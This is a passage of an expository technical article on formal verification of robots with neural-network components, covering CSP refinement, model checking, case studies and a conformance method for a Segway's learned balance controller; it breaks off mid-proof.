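# Reactive and physical-dynamics properties in the verification of robots with learned components

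## Responding to events and moving through space: two kinds of safety property

Verifying a robot means showing, by mathematical argument, that it meets a stated requirement in every situation that a model of the robot allows. Engineers want this assurance when a failure could injure someone or wreck an expensive machine, as with driverless cars, drones that inspect mines and robots in nuclear plants. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) surveyed the field in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* and concluded that testing and simulation alone do not give enough evidence to certify such machines. They also called autonomous robots inherently hybrid, because hardware and software both determine what they do. A requirement can therefore concern how a robot's software responds to events or how its body moves, and the two kinds involve different mathematics.

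A robot is treated here as control software running on a platform in an environment. The control software takes in sensor data and issues commands. The platform is the robot's hardware and embedded software, which the control software deals with only as a set of events, variables and operations. The environment is everything else, such as the floor, walls, people, wind and water. *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, by Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, uses this approach to model a Segway, a two-wheeled machine that falls over unless its motors keep correcting its balance. The platform supplies sensor readings as events and offers operations that drive the motors. The software runs in a cycle and sets new motor speeds on each pass.

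A learned component is a part of the robot, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. It can sit at several points between sensor and motor. In the Segway, a small network handles control, replacing the hand-written routine that turns an angle error into a correction. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes learned components used for perception, in a low-cost underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable and uses neural networks to label the regions of its sonar images. A learned component can also do planning, such as finding a path. Its position matters a good deal for verification. The Segway's old routine defines, at least roughly, what a correct motor correction is, but nobody has a formula for which sonar echoes are a pipe.

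### Event traces and trajectories

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor, detects an obstacle and brakes. An event trace is the sequence of events observed in one run, here ⟨obstacle, stop⟩. It gives the order of events but not distances, and in its simplest form it doesn't give times either. A trajectory is the path of the continuous state over time in one run, here the position p(t) and speed v(t) at every instant t, including instants when no event occurs. When the robot drives in a straight line, the trajectory obeys p′ = v and v′ = a, where the prime means rate of change over time and a is the acceleration that the software selects.

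Equations like these describe what control engineers call the plant, the physical system that a controller acts on. The controller reads the plant's state and chooses *a*, and the resulting state is the controller's next input, so the two form a closed loop. A model that contains both the controller's discrete steps and the plant's continuous evolution is a hybrid system. In the model that Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) build in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, the control program makes a choice, the differential equations run for at most ε seconds, and this cycle repeats any number of times. They model the controller and plant together because neither alone captures the full behaviour of a robot and its surroundings.

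The two kinds of property follow from the two kinds of record. A reactive property is a claim about which events the software accepts, refuses or produces, and in what order, as it interacts with its environment. Some examples:

- A stop command follows every obstacle event.
- A robot that passes a table leg to a person does so only after it has confirmed the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure. (This is a manufacturing case that Farrell and colleagues report.)
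- The Segway's angle network sends its output only after both of its inputs have arrived, and never refuses an input that is still outstanding.

A physical-dynamics property is a claim about continuous quantities such as position and speed as they change over time:

- The distance between the robot and every stationary obstacle stays above zero. Mitsch and colleagues call this static safety.
- A gantry robot keeps a minimum separation from a human operator.
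- A vehicle in the wind stays within 3 units of the middle of the road, provided that the sensor error never exceeds 0.25 and the wind never shifts by more than 1. Daggitt (2026) uses this example, with a neural network as the steering controller.

The usual model for events is a discrete transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the transitions between states that each action allows. For motion, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) explains that a basic statement compares a real-valued function of the state with a threshold, and the requirement sets the time interval over which the comparison must hold. Researchers tend to focus on one kind of property or the other. *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Yan et al., 2025) aims to prove "reactive,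 communication-based" properties of software that contains a neural network. It contrasts this with the dominant approach, which puts scenario, platform and software into one hybrid automaton, a state machine with differential equations inside its states.

### Stopping in 0.9 metres

A robot drives at 2 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes act up to 0.2 s after the obstacle event and then slow it at 4 m/s². During the delay the robot covers up to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m. Braking from speed v at rate b takes a distance of v²/(2b), which is 4/8 = 0.5 m, so the robot needs up to 0.9 m to stop.

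This is the simplest case of a formula that Mitsch and colleagues use, the one in which the robot does not speed up during the delay. If it accelerated at 1 m/s² for those 0.2 s, it would be moving at 2.2 m/s when the brakes came on, and the distance would grow to 1.025 m.

Suppose the claim is that a stop command follows every obstacle event, and the sensor first reports the obstacle at 0.8 m. The software issues the command, so the trace is ⟨obstacle, stop⟩ and the claim holds. But when the brakes act, the robot has 0.4 m left and needs 0.5 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at roughly 0.89 m/s. The trace contains every event in the right order, but a trace of events cannot record the 0.8 m distance.

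The reactive property can also fail while the physical one holds. If the robot is standing still when the sensor reports an obstacle, the software might receive the event and then hang. It never issues a stop command, so the reactive claim is false. The robot never moves, however, so it doesn't run into anything. A moving obstacle might still hit it, but the robot trivially satisfies the requirement that Mitsch and colleagues call passive safety, which is a positive distance to all obstacles whenever the robot's speed is not zero.

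So neither property implies the other. Inferring safe motion from the stop command also requires that the sensor reports every obstacle while it is still more than 0.9 m away, that the robot never exceeds 2 m/s, that the brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s², and that the delay never exceeds 0.2 s. The first three conditions are about the physical world, and the last is about time.

### Deadlines and changes of mode

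In formal methods, a safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually happens. The reactive claim in the example, "a stop command follows every obstacle event", is a liveness property because it sets no deadline. An observer can never declare it violated, since the command might still come. Adding "within 0.2 s" makes it a safety property, because an observer with a clock can see it fail. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011), in *Reactive Safety*, point out that this distinction affects how feasible it is to monitor or check a property. Both versions of the claim are safety claims in the everyday sense that someone may get hurt if they are false.

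The deadline also appears in both kinds of model. A model of events with a clock can show whether the software always issues the command in time, but not why the deadline should be 0.2 s rather than 0.3 s. That choice depends on physics, since at 2 m/s each further tenth of a second adds 0.2 m to the stopping distance. The motion model also needs some bound on the delay. Mitsch and colleagues note that without one their robot would not be safe, because its control program might never run.

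The same mode change can also be studied as an event or as motion. The controller in the model can brake, keep the robot still if it has already stopped, or accelerate along a new curve. Someone who studies events will ask which of these choices can follow which sensor report, and whether the software can get stuck between them. Someone who studies motion will put the matching acceleration into the differential equations (−b for braking, zero for standing still, A for speeding up) and ask where the robot ends up.

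Reactive and physical-dynamics properties therefore differ in the models and questions involved, not in whether they concern the robot's software or its wheels. For example, one can ask whether the Segway's angle network exchanges messages in the right order and keeps its output close to that of the routine it replaced, and also whether the Segway stays upright. A full safety argument would need to answer each of these questions.

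### The word "reactive"

"Reactive" has two technical meanings that nearly contradict each other when applied to neural networks. The older one, from formal methods, goes back to David Harel and Amir Pnueli, who contrasted reactive systems with transformational ones, which take an input and produce an output. A reactive system has to "maintain a certain ongoing relationship, so to speak, with its environment", in Harel and Pnueli's words as quoted in *Composition, Cooperation, and Coordination of Computational Systems* (2016). Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, gave operating systems and programs that control industrial plants as examples, and argued that one should specify such systems by the sequences of states or events they generate. The definition does not depend on whether a system has memory, and most reactive systems keep a long record of past events.

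In work on agents, "reactive" can also mean memoryless, so that the agent maps the present stimulus to a response with no stored state and no plan. Some authors call a feed-forward network a "reactive agent" for this reason. By the Harel and Pnueli definition, the network alone is closer to a transformational system, since it takes numbers as input, computes numbers as output and stops. The software component around the network is reactive in their sense, because it accepts inputs, runs the network, sends the result and starts again. The 2016 paper similarly objects that even reactive systems work step by step, and that each step still has a function for the engineer to implement. In the Segway's angle component, the network is that function. The term "reactive property" always refers to ongoing interaction rather than the absence of memory.

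### What a network computes, and what a test can settle

A feed-forward network consists of layers of nodes, and numbers pass through it in one direction. Each node multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, x), which changes negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if a node has weights 2 and −1 and bias −0.5, inputs of 0.6 and 0.2 give a total of 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the node outputs 0.5. Inputs of 0.3 and 0.2 give a total of −0.1, so it outputs 0.

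Once training has set the weights and biases, the network is a mathematical function from a list of n numbers to a list of m numbers, and the same input always gives the same output. The Segway's angle network has two inputs and one output. The function is also piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into regions, and within each region the output is a linear formula of the inputs.

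Learned controllers are difficult to verify because nobody chose the formulas they compute, even though one could write those formulas out for a small network. An engineer can usually say why a line of code in a hand-written controller is there, and that reason often becomes a step in the proof, but there is no such reason for a weight. Manganaris and colleagues add that learned robot controllers do poorly in situations unlike their training data and are vulnerable to inputs crafted to mislead them, so good behaviour on familiar inputs is weak evidence of good behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

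Unlike a proof, a test checks only particular inputs. It runs the network or the robot on them and compares the result with what the engineer expected. If the Segway network's two inputs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, trying every combination in steps of 0.01 takes 101 × 101 = 10,201 tests, which a computer finishes almost at once. The points between them remain unchecked. With ten inputs, the same grid has more than 10²⁰ points. Engineers can search more cleverly, and falsification, which deliberately searches for an input that violates the requirement, is good at finding bugs. But failing to find a violation does not prove that the requirement always holds.

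A proof covers every input in a stated range, including the infinitely many that are never tested. Piecewise linearity helps because a solver can handle a whole region at once. A proof about the closed loop likewise covers every run that the model permits.

But the proof applies only to the model. Mitsch and colleagues say that formal verification cannot show whether a model is realistic, and they treat tests and simulation as complements to it. Simulation has the same limitation because it also runs on a model. Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm for catching space debris and examined them in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation hit the limits of the actual hardware.

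## Checking event-driven behaviour with process algebra, automata and temporal logic

To check a reactive property, an engineer models the control software in terms of its events, states the requirement formally, and runs a tool that checks whether the model meets it. The main notations are process algebra, automata and temporal logic. All three predate today's learned controllers and treat software as something a person designed step by step.

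### Traces and refusals in CSP

CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a process algebra that Tony Hoare introduced in the 1970s, describes a system as processes that interact only through events. An event happens only when every process that shares it is ready for it. Ye, Foster and Woodcock (2023), in *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees*, list some twenty operators, of which four are enough for a small example:

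- a → P (prefix) performs the event a and then behaves like P.
- P □ Q (external choice) offers the first events of both processes, and the surroundings pick one.
- P ∥ Q (parallel composition) runs both processes at once, and they perform the events they share together.
- P \ E (hiding) turns the events in the set E into internal steps that nobody outside can see or block.

Suppose the robot in the corridor can also turn. Its software has four events: *obstacle*, *stop*, *turn* (a turn begins) and *done* (the turn ends).

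```
DRIVE   = (obstacle → stop → DRIVE) □ (turn → TURNING)
TURNING = done → DRIVE
```

During a turn the software accepts only *done*. The designer had wanted an obstacle to interrupt the turn:

```
SPEC      = (obstacle → stop → SPEC) □ (turn → SPEC_TURN)
SPEC_TURN = (obstacle → stop → SPEC) □ (done → SPEC)
```

The simplest comparison uses traces. DRIVE refines SPEC in the traces model if every trace of DRIVE is also a trace of SPEC, which is the case here. Both have the trace ⟨turn, done, obstacle, stop⟩. Only SPEC has ⟨turn, obstacle, stop⟩, but a missing trace doesn't count as a violation in this model, so a robot that never does anything meets every specification.

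The stable-failures model also records failures, which are pairs (s, X) where s is a trace and X is a set of events that the process can refuse after s. DRIVE has the failure (⟨turn⟩, {obstacle}). SPEC doesn't, because after *turn* it must accept both *obstacle* and *done*. Refinement in this model requires every failure of DRIVE to be a failure of SPEC, so the check now fails, and the offending pair identifies the refused event and the trace that led to it. Comparing traces also could not establish that the Segway's angle network never refuses an outstanding input, because that requirement is about refusals.

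Parallel composition shows that the fault can cause a deadlock. Let JAM = turn → obstacle → stop → JAM describe a corridor in which something always blocks the robot halfway through a turn. In DRIVE ∥ JAM, with all four events shared, the software waits for *done* after the first *turn* while the corridor offers only *obstacle*, so neither can proceed.

Hiding events can make a fault harder to see. To an observer who sees only *obstacle* and *stop*, the software is DRIVE \ {turn, done}, which can turn endlessly without any visible event. This is called livelock, or divergence. The stable-failures model records refusals only in states with no internal step pending, and the hidden process has no such state until it accepts an obstacle. It therefore passes a comparison with the simple requirement REPORT = obstacle → stop → REPORT. The check fails in a third model, failures/divergences, which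 also records livelocks. SPEC would fail there too with the same events hidden, since it allows any number of turns in a row.

### From a robot design to a model that a tool can check

Most roboticists draw state machines, often informally, and program from the drawings rather than write CSP. RoboChart, a diagram notation from the University of York, gives each drawing an exact meaning in CSP. A RoboChart module contains one robotic platform and one or more controllers, and each controller contains one or more state machines. A transition between states can have a trigger event, a guard condition and an action. In the chemical detector that Ye and colleagues use as an example, the platform supplies gas, obstacle and odometer readings and offers operations for moving. One controller analyses the gas and sends the events *turn*, *stop* and *resume* to the other, which moves the robot.

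RoboTool, the accompanying software, translates a module into CSP for FDR, a tool that checks refinement automatically. An engineer can write common requirements in controlled English ("is deadlock free", "is deterministic") and others as CSP processes. *RoboStar technology*, by Cavalcanti, Barnett and colleagues, applies this to a driverless pod whose safety driver holds a dead man's handle. One state machine reads the handle and publishes a speed limit. Every reading must produce a speed limit, so the CSP process for this requirement allows only a speed-limit event after a reading.

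They check this requirement in the traces model, where a machine that took a reading and then froze would also pass. The claim therefore also depends on their separate proofs that the machine has no deadlocks and no livelocks, which show that it can't freeze, and on the fact that the only visible event it can perform after a reading is the speed limit.

RoboChart expresses deadlines with clocks and time limits, which RoboTool translates into tock-CSP, a dialect of CSP in which an event named *tock* marks each unit of time. The requirement "stop within 0.2 s" becomes a limit on the number of tocks between *obstacle* and *stop*. If tocks are 0.1 s apart, the safe limit is one. With a limit of two, nearly 0.3 s could pass, because the obstacle might appear just after one tock and the stop command might come just before the third tock after that.

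RoboTool also generates models for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM attaches probabilities to the transitions and calculates how likely an outcome is. For example, it can check whether a patrol has at least a 0.95 probability of finishing before the battery runs low. The accuracy of the result depends on the probabilities that the engineer supplies.

### Temporal logic and the search for a counterexample

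Instead of writing the requirement as a second process, an engineer can write it as a formula. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs, with G for "always" and F for "eventually". The claim that a stop command follows every obstacle event is

G (obstacle → F stop)

where the arrow now means "implies". A model checker searches for a run that breaks the formula, that is, one in which an obstacle event occurs and no stop ever follows. It builds an automaton that accepts exactly the bad runs, lets it run in step with the model, and explores the combined states. In a finite model, if any bad infinite run exists, there is one that consists of a path followed by a loop, so the tool looks for a reachable loop of the bad kind. If it finds one, it prints the path and the loop as a counterexample. If it has explored every combined state and found none, the formula holds. For a requirement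 that a single bad state can violate, such as "no two robots ever overlap", the tool only has to look for that state, and the counterexample is a finite path.

DRIVE satisfies the formula because it always issues *stop* after accepting *obstacle*. Neither the formula nor the traces reveal the turning fault, because a refused event never happens. The engineer could add a variable *blocked*, which is true from the moment something is in the way until the robot stops, and check G (blocked → F stop). The model checker then finds a loop of turns in which the robot stays blocked and never accepts *obstacle*. The engineer could exclude this loop by assuming fairness, meaning that the software eventually accepts any event it keeps having the chance to accept. The formula then holds, but the robot still cannot respond to an obstacle during a turn, a fault that only a deadline would expose.

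Timed automata, which are state machines with real-valued clocks, are better suited to deadlines. UPPAAL is the usual model checker for them. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes work by Dust and colleagues on ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System, which connects a robot's programs by messages. They modelled the executor, which decides which waiting message handler runs next, and checked how long a handler can wait and whether a message buffer can overflow. A long wait or an overflow could delay or lose an obstacle report even if the software's own logic is correct.

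Other tools start from behaviour trees, a graphical language for sequencing a robot's tasks. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) translates these trees for the model checker nuXmv, which can check both LTL and computation tree logic (CTL). CTL can distinguish what happens on all runs from what happens on at least one. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) also runs the translated model on the robot, so the robot executes the same model that is checked.

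### Recent robot case studies

Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, checked five robots that cross each other's paths on a shared floor. In Timed Rebeca, each robot is an actor that handles queued messages one at a time. The floor is a grid of 50 × 50 cells, each 0.255 m wide. A robot hops from cell to cell, and each hop takes a time equal to its distance divided by the robot's speed.

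The study checked three properties in CTL. AG (collisions = 0) means that no run contains a collision. A similar formula limits how often a robot can fail to find a new route. The third, EF (all robots done), requires only that at least one run brings every robot to its goal, so it is weaker than the informal requirement that all of them eventually arrive.

| Robot speeds | Laser scan every | States explored | Model checker's result | Simulation runs that failed |
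|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 m/s, mixed | 100 ms | 19,264 | all properties hold | 0 of 5 |
| all 0.9 m/s | 140 ms | 3,074 | collision | 3 of 5 |
| all 0.5 m/s | 100 ms | 6,816 | collision | 2 of 5 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 m/s, mixed | 140 ms | 1,740 | collision | 5 of 5 |

The first check covered 43,814 transitions and took 496 milliseconds. The others stopped early because the tool halts at the first collision. The third row best shows why exhaustive checking is useful. All five robots moved slowly, but because their speeds and waiting times were equal, they tended to reach the crossings together. Three of the five simulation runs went well, so an engineer who ran only one would probably have missed the problem.

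Trinh and colleagues check collision freedom, a physical-dynamics property, by dividing motion into events. For this to be safe, they require each cell to be narrower than the robot's length divided by √2 (0.283 m for these 0.4 m robots), so that no collision occurs between two hops. Crossing a cell must also take longer than two laser scans, which limits the speed to 1.275 m/s with a scan every 100 ms. They support these conditions with arguments, spot checks and simulation, but leave a formal proof to future work.

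The model also simplifies braking by having a robot stop when an obstacle is within 0.3 m, whatever its speed. A real robot moving at 0.9 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs 0.405 m to stop.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. Its controller has three modes. The robot slows down if the dose rate passes a first threshold, and halts and waits for retrieval if it passes a second. In both of these modes the controller ignores commands from the operator, and a low battery ends the mission in any mode. The paper uses FDR with tock-CSP to check the mode logic and PRISM to calculate the probability that a mission succeeds. Radiation appears only as readings above or below a threshold, which is enough for checking the mode logic.

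Writing the requirements is a large part of the work in such studies. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automate some of it with sentence templates, which their tool turns into assertions for FDR, PRISM or the theorem prover Isabelle. They applied the method to four systems, including a robot that removes screws and a battery-powered mail robot.

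### State explosion and compositional proof

A model checker that lists states one by one runs into state explosion. Ten components with ten states each can have 10¹⁰ joint states, and each variable multiplies that total by the number of values it can take. When Trinh and colleagues doubled the number of robots to ten, on a larger grid but with paths no longer than before, the state count rose from 19,264 to 434,615. With more robots or longer paths, their 16 GB laptop ran out of memory. The timed version of the dead man's handle has 1,231,879 states, even though the handle is a single small state machine.

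A checker can handle many more states, though still a limited number, if it compresses the model by merging states that no observer could tell apart. Ye and colleagues cite a capacity of 10¹² compressed states, or roughly 10²⁰ before compression, for a version of FDR that runs on a computer cluster.

Theorem proving avoids listing every state. *Automated Compositional Verification for Robotic State Machines using Isabelle/HOL* (Yan, Foster and Habli, 2023) turns each transition of a RoboChart machine into an operation with a precondition and an update. It then proves that a chosen invariant holds at the start and that each operation preserves it. The proofs treat variables as symbols, so they cover infinitely many values. If a designer changes one transition, only the proofs about that transition need repeating.

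The main case is the safety monitor of an underwater vehicle. The vehicle plans its local path with machine learning, but the monitor contains none, so that engineers can verify it. The monitor switches between four modes, including one for avoiding collisions. Two of its requirements are that the collision-avoidance mode can lead only to operator control or back to itself, and that the operator can always ask for control in any other mode. Each of these requirements took 18 short proofs, one for the starting state and 17 for the operations. Proving that the monitor never deadlocks took about 20 seconds.

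Other proofs took more than 20 minutes or timed out. The team added a lemma that let one of the failed proofs finish in about 90 seconds. A person also has to supply strong enough invariants. The method divides the work within a single state machine, so it does not by itself solve the problem of ten robots acting at once.

### Real numbers and the robot's surroundings

FDR does not support real numbers, so for the dead man's handle Cavalcanti and colleagues replaced them with the integers from −2 to 2, each standing for a case such as "above the maximum" or "in range". This is reasonable when the software only compares a reading with thresholds, but riskier when it does arithmetic. FDR's printed output for the handle lists as unreachable the state that scales in-range readings, while the summary table counts every state as reachable. It is hard to tell whether the unreachable result reflects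 the design or the five-value approximation.

Isabelle can reason about real numbers directly. Yan and colleagues could not check the underwater monitor for deadlock in FDR because the positions and speeds are real-valued. But their Isabelle model represents motion only as a step that adds velocity to position. It has no equations for thrust, drag or currents, so its results concern the monitor's decisions rather than the vehicle's path.

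The model also leaves out most of the detail of the robot's surroundings. Unless the engineer specifies otherwise, it allows the platform's events to occur at any time and in any order. This is cautious, since a requirement proved under this assumption holds in every environment that can produce those events. But it also produces counterexamples that could never happen, such as a robot finishing a turn it never started.

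The usual response is to write down the assumptions and verify the software under them. Cavalcanti and colleagues, who are developing a controlled form of English called RoboWorld for writing such assumptions, observe that practitioners often neglect them. In their example, a RoboChart machine reacts to an obstacle instantly, whereas a program that runs in cycles detects it only at the next sampling time. The two behave alike only under the assumption that nothing happens between samples.

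In CSP, an assumption can be written as another process running in parallel. Let ENV = (obstacle → stop → ENV) □ (turn → done → ENV), a corridor in which obstacles never appear during a turn. With ENV running beside both DRIVE and SPEC, the comparison of refusals succeeds, although the software has not changed. The software is correct only if the real corridor behaves like ENV, and an engineer needs facts about doors, people and sensor range to show that it does.

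## Proofs about control software that contains a trained network

People designed every state machine in the examples so far, but the Segway's angle controller is a trained network. The researchers at York who work on RoboChart treat the old hand-written controller as the specification and prove that the network can replace it if the rest of the design can tolerate a stated numerical error. Attala and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and generalised it in 2025. Many of the proofs are in Attala's doctoral thesis, *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (2023).

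### The old angle controller

In each cycle of the Segway software, a state machine named BalanceSTM reads the sensors and collects corrections from three small controllers, for tilt, speed and rotation. It adds the tilt and speed corrections for both motors, then adds the rotation correction for the right motor and subtracts it for the left. If the tilt is too large to recover from, it stops the motors instead.

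The angle controller computes

correction = P · error + D · difference

where the error is the measured tilt, the difference is a gyroscope reading of how fast the tilt is changing, and P and D are constants. (The 2025 paper prints a product at one point, but its solver queries use the sum, as do the state machine and contract in the thesis.) The controller's name in the model is AnglePID, after a common design whose "I" stands for an integral, a running total of past errors. Despite the name, it has no integral term.

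The missing term matters because there are limits on what a network can replace. Attala and colleagues write that a network "cannot implement reactive behaviour", meaning behaviour in which inputs and outputs alternate in a pattern determined by the surroundings. The corridor robot's software is reactive in this sense, because what it accepts next depends on whether an obstacle or a turn came first. A feed-forward network needs all its inputs before it can compute anything, and it stores nothing from one computation to the next.

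The specification must therefore be a controller that accepts all its inputs, produces all its outputs, and then starts again with no memory of the previous cycle. An integral term would break this rule unless another component kept the running total and supplied it as an extra input.

The reactive behaviour stays in the software around the network. BalanceSTM determines when to request a correction and uses two flags to limit requests to one per cycle. In the original design, it called the angle controller as a subroutine. Attala moved the controller into a separate component that runs in parallel and exchanges events with BalanceSTM, and reports that each version refines the other. An engineer may need to restructure other designs similarly to create a component that a network can replace.

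### Nodes and layers as processes

The Segway network has two inputs, one hidden node and one output node. With the weights and biases in the thesis, it computes

```
hidden = max(0, 1.22838 · error + 0.132874 · difference + 0.125424)
output = max(0, 0.744636 · hidden − 0.107753)
```

The York semantics represents this calculation as communicating processes. For each connection into a node, one process receives a value, multiplies it by the weight and passes on the product. Each node also has a collator process, which adds the products and the bias, applies the ReLU function and sends the result to the next layer. All nodes in a layer run in parallel, and neighbouring layers synchronise on the values that pass between them.

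Suppose both inputs are 0.5. The two connections into the hidden node pass on 0.6142 and 0.0664. The collator adds these to the bias of 0.1254 and sends the sum, 0.806. The output node turns this into 0.492. Each of these numbers is sent in an event. For example, *layerRes.1.1.0.806* is the event in which node 1 of layer 1 sends 0.806.

Hiding then makes the internal events invisible, so BalanceSTM deals with the same three events as before: *anewError* and *adiff* for the inputs, and *angleOutputE* for the output. The 2025 version adds a process that scales the physical inputs to the range used in training and scales the output back. That version also lets the network stop when the rest of the software terminates.

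That version uses Circus, a language that combines CSP with the data notation Z. Ten rules define the translation from a RoboChart diagram, and the full set is in a draft report from RoboSAPIENS, a European project that partly funded the work.

Describing the network as a set of parallel processes, even though its formula takes only two lines, makes it an ordinary component of the software model. An analysis of deadlock or the order of events can then cover all the components together. For example, if the network failed to accept one of its inputs, BalanceSTM would wait forever and the motors would keep their last speeds.

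The parallel description also makes proofs harder because its internal events can occur in many different orders, so the proofs use a simpler version that processes the nodes one at a time. Attala used FDR to show that the two versions are equivalent for a variety of input and layer sizes. This is good evidence, but not a proof, that they are equivalent for networks of every size.

FDR was less useful for comparing the network with the old controller because it cannot handle real numbers. Attala and colleagues found that the network and the old controller refined each other when values were restricted to a small discrete set. They used Isabelle for real values.

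### Reactive contracts

Proofs in Isabelle require each component's behaviour to be written as a logical formula. The York method uses a reactive contract, which consists of a precondition, a postcondition and a pericondition. The first two are standard for ordinary programs, where they describe the state before and after a run. The pericondition describes the moments in between, when the component is waiting for its surroundings.

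| Part of the contract | What it describes | One cycle of the old angle controller |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | When the component is free of livelock | Always |
| Pericondition | The traces after which it waits, and the events it cannot refuse at that point | At the start it accepts the error. After the error it accepts the difference. After both it offers the correction. |
| Postcondition | The complete trace and the final state | ⟨error, difference, correction⟩, where the correction is P · error + D · difference |

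The pericondition contains the same information as the failures of a CSP process. The corridor robot that ignored obstacles during a turn would violate a pericondition requiring it to accept *obstacle* after *turn*.

The network's contract has the same structure as the old controller's. Its precondition is always true, because a feed-forward network never computes endlessly. While the network is waiting for inputs, it cannot refuse the next one. Once it has them all, it cannot refuse to send the result of the next node, and the cycle ends when the last output node has sent its value. The main difference is that the old controller's contract relates outputs to inputs by a predicate, which could allow several outputs for the same inputs, while the network's contract defines a single output, calculated from the weights and biases.

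The contracts do not record time. They can show that the network always offers a correction after receiving its inputs, but not that it does so before the next cycle is due.

### Conformance

Plain refinement would require the network to give exactly the same corrections as the formula, which a trained network almost never does. The York method therefore uses conformance. A network conforms to a controller within ε if it refines a relaxed version of the controller that may also send any output value within ε of the correct one. Under the 2025 definition, the engineer chooses which channels get this tolerance, and all other communication must match exactly.

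If the old controller's output for two inputs of 0.5 were 0.500, the network's 0.492 would be acceptable with ε = 0.01 but not with ε = 0.005. A network that refused an input or sent its output too early would be unacceptable for any value of ε.

If a detailed design refines an abstract one, and the network conforms to the detailed design within ε, then the network also conforms to the abstract design within ε. An engineer can therefore restructure the software by ordinary refinement, as with the angle controller, before adding the network.

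Two successive replacements can each stay within the tolerance ε but together exceed it. With ε = 0.085, an output of 0.58 is acceptable in place of 0.50, and 0.66 is acceptable in place of 0.58, but 0.66 is not acceptable in place of 0.50. So an engineer who retrains the network should compare the new version with the original controller rather than with the previous network, or add the two tolerances.

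Attala also warns that conformance is not compositional in general: replacing one component within ε does not guarantee that the whole system stays within ε. For example, if software sends a stop command whenever a correction exceeds 0.5, and the formula gives 0.45 but the network gives 0.52, this small numerical error triggers a stop command that the formula would not. The 2025 paper does rely on compositionality, but for the step from one cycle of the controller to endless repetition, which is reasonable because a controller without memory starts each cycle afresh.

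The Segway design avoids the threshold problem within a single cycle. BalanceSTM uses the measured tilt, not the network's output, to decide whether to stop the motors. Otherwise, it only adds the output to the other corrections, so an error of at most ε in the angle correction leads to an error of at most ε in each motor command.

A conformance proof allows some results about the original software to carry over to the version with the network. For the original model, Attala and colleagues proved that if P is the only non-zero constant and the tilt is in the recoverable range, both motors receive P times the tilt. They conclude that the same holds for the version with the network, up to a tolerance. But a conformance proof covers only particular values of P and D, so the network has to conform to a controller with the constants that the property assumes.

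### Reducing conformance to arithmetic

A theorem in the 2025 paper lets verifiers prove conformance by comparing outputs, instead of reasoning from the definition about traces and refusals for every new network. If, for all inputs, the network's output (after scaling back) differs by at most ε from every output that the old controller allows for those inputs, then the network component conforms to the old controller within ε.

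The theorem works because, once the internal events are hidden, the two contracts can differ only in the value on the output event. Both components accept their inputs, offer their outputs and start again, and neither can get stuck.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. If the old controller allows several outputs for the same inputs, refinement only requires the network to stay close to one of them, while the theorem requires it to stay close to all of them. This makes no difference for the Segway, because the formula gives only one output.

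The remaining question is about a mathematical function, and a specialised solver can answer it. The York group uses Marabou, which searches for an input that satisfies given constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. Once Marabou fixes which ReLU nodes output zero, the network is linear, and linear arithmetic can determine whether a suitable input exists for that combination of nodes. Marabou works through the combinations, trying to rule out many at a time, and either returns a suitable input or reports that none exists.

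The engineer describes a violation of the tolerance and hopes that Marabou finds no example. If Marabou finds one, it returns the exact inputs that cause the excessive error, and the engineer can use them to retrain the network. Marabou cannot calculate the smallest ε that would pass, so the engineer must choose a value and test it.

### Why a finite set of queries is enough

Marabou cannot take an arbitrary controller function F and compare it with the network at every point. The 2025 paper solves this for functions that are increasing in every input, such as the Segway's formula with positive P and D. It divides each input's range into intervals, which splits the input space into small cells. In each cell, F has its lowest value, F(min), at the corner where all inputs are lowest, and its highest value, F(max), at the opposite corner. These are fixed numbers, so Marabou can use them as bounds.

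For each cell, the query asks whether there is any input in the cell where the network's output N(x) satisfies

N(x) ≤ F(max) − ε − δ or N(x) ≥ F(min) + ε + δ

Here δ is a very small positive number. An error violates the tolerance when it is strictly greater than ε, but Marabou accepts only "at most" and "at least" constraints, so the query checks for errors of at least ε + δ.

Suppose that Marabou finds no such input. Then everywhere in the cell

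F(max) − ε − δ < N(x) < F(min) + ε + δ

Because F is increasing, F(x) lies between F(min) and F(max) for every x in the cell. N(x) is less than F(min) + ε + δ, which is at most F(x) + ε + δ, and greater than F(max) − ε − δ, which is at least F(x) − ε − δ. The network's output is therefore within ε + δ of F(x) throughout the cell. If this bound holds in every cell and the cells cover the whole input range, it holds for every input.

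Strictly, this gives a tolerance of ε + δ rather than the ε stated in the paper's theorem. Because δ is one millionth, the difference has no practical importance here.

The argument also shows how fine the grid must be. No number can be greater than F(max) − ε − δ and less than F(min) + ε + δ unless

F(max) − F(min) < 2(ε + δ)

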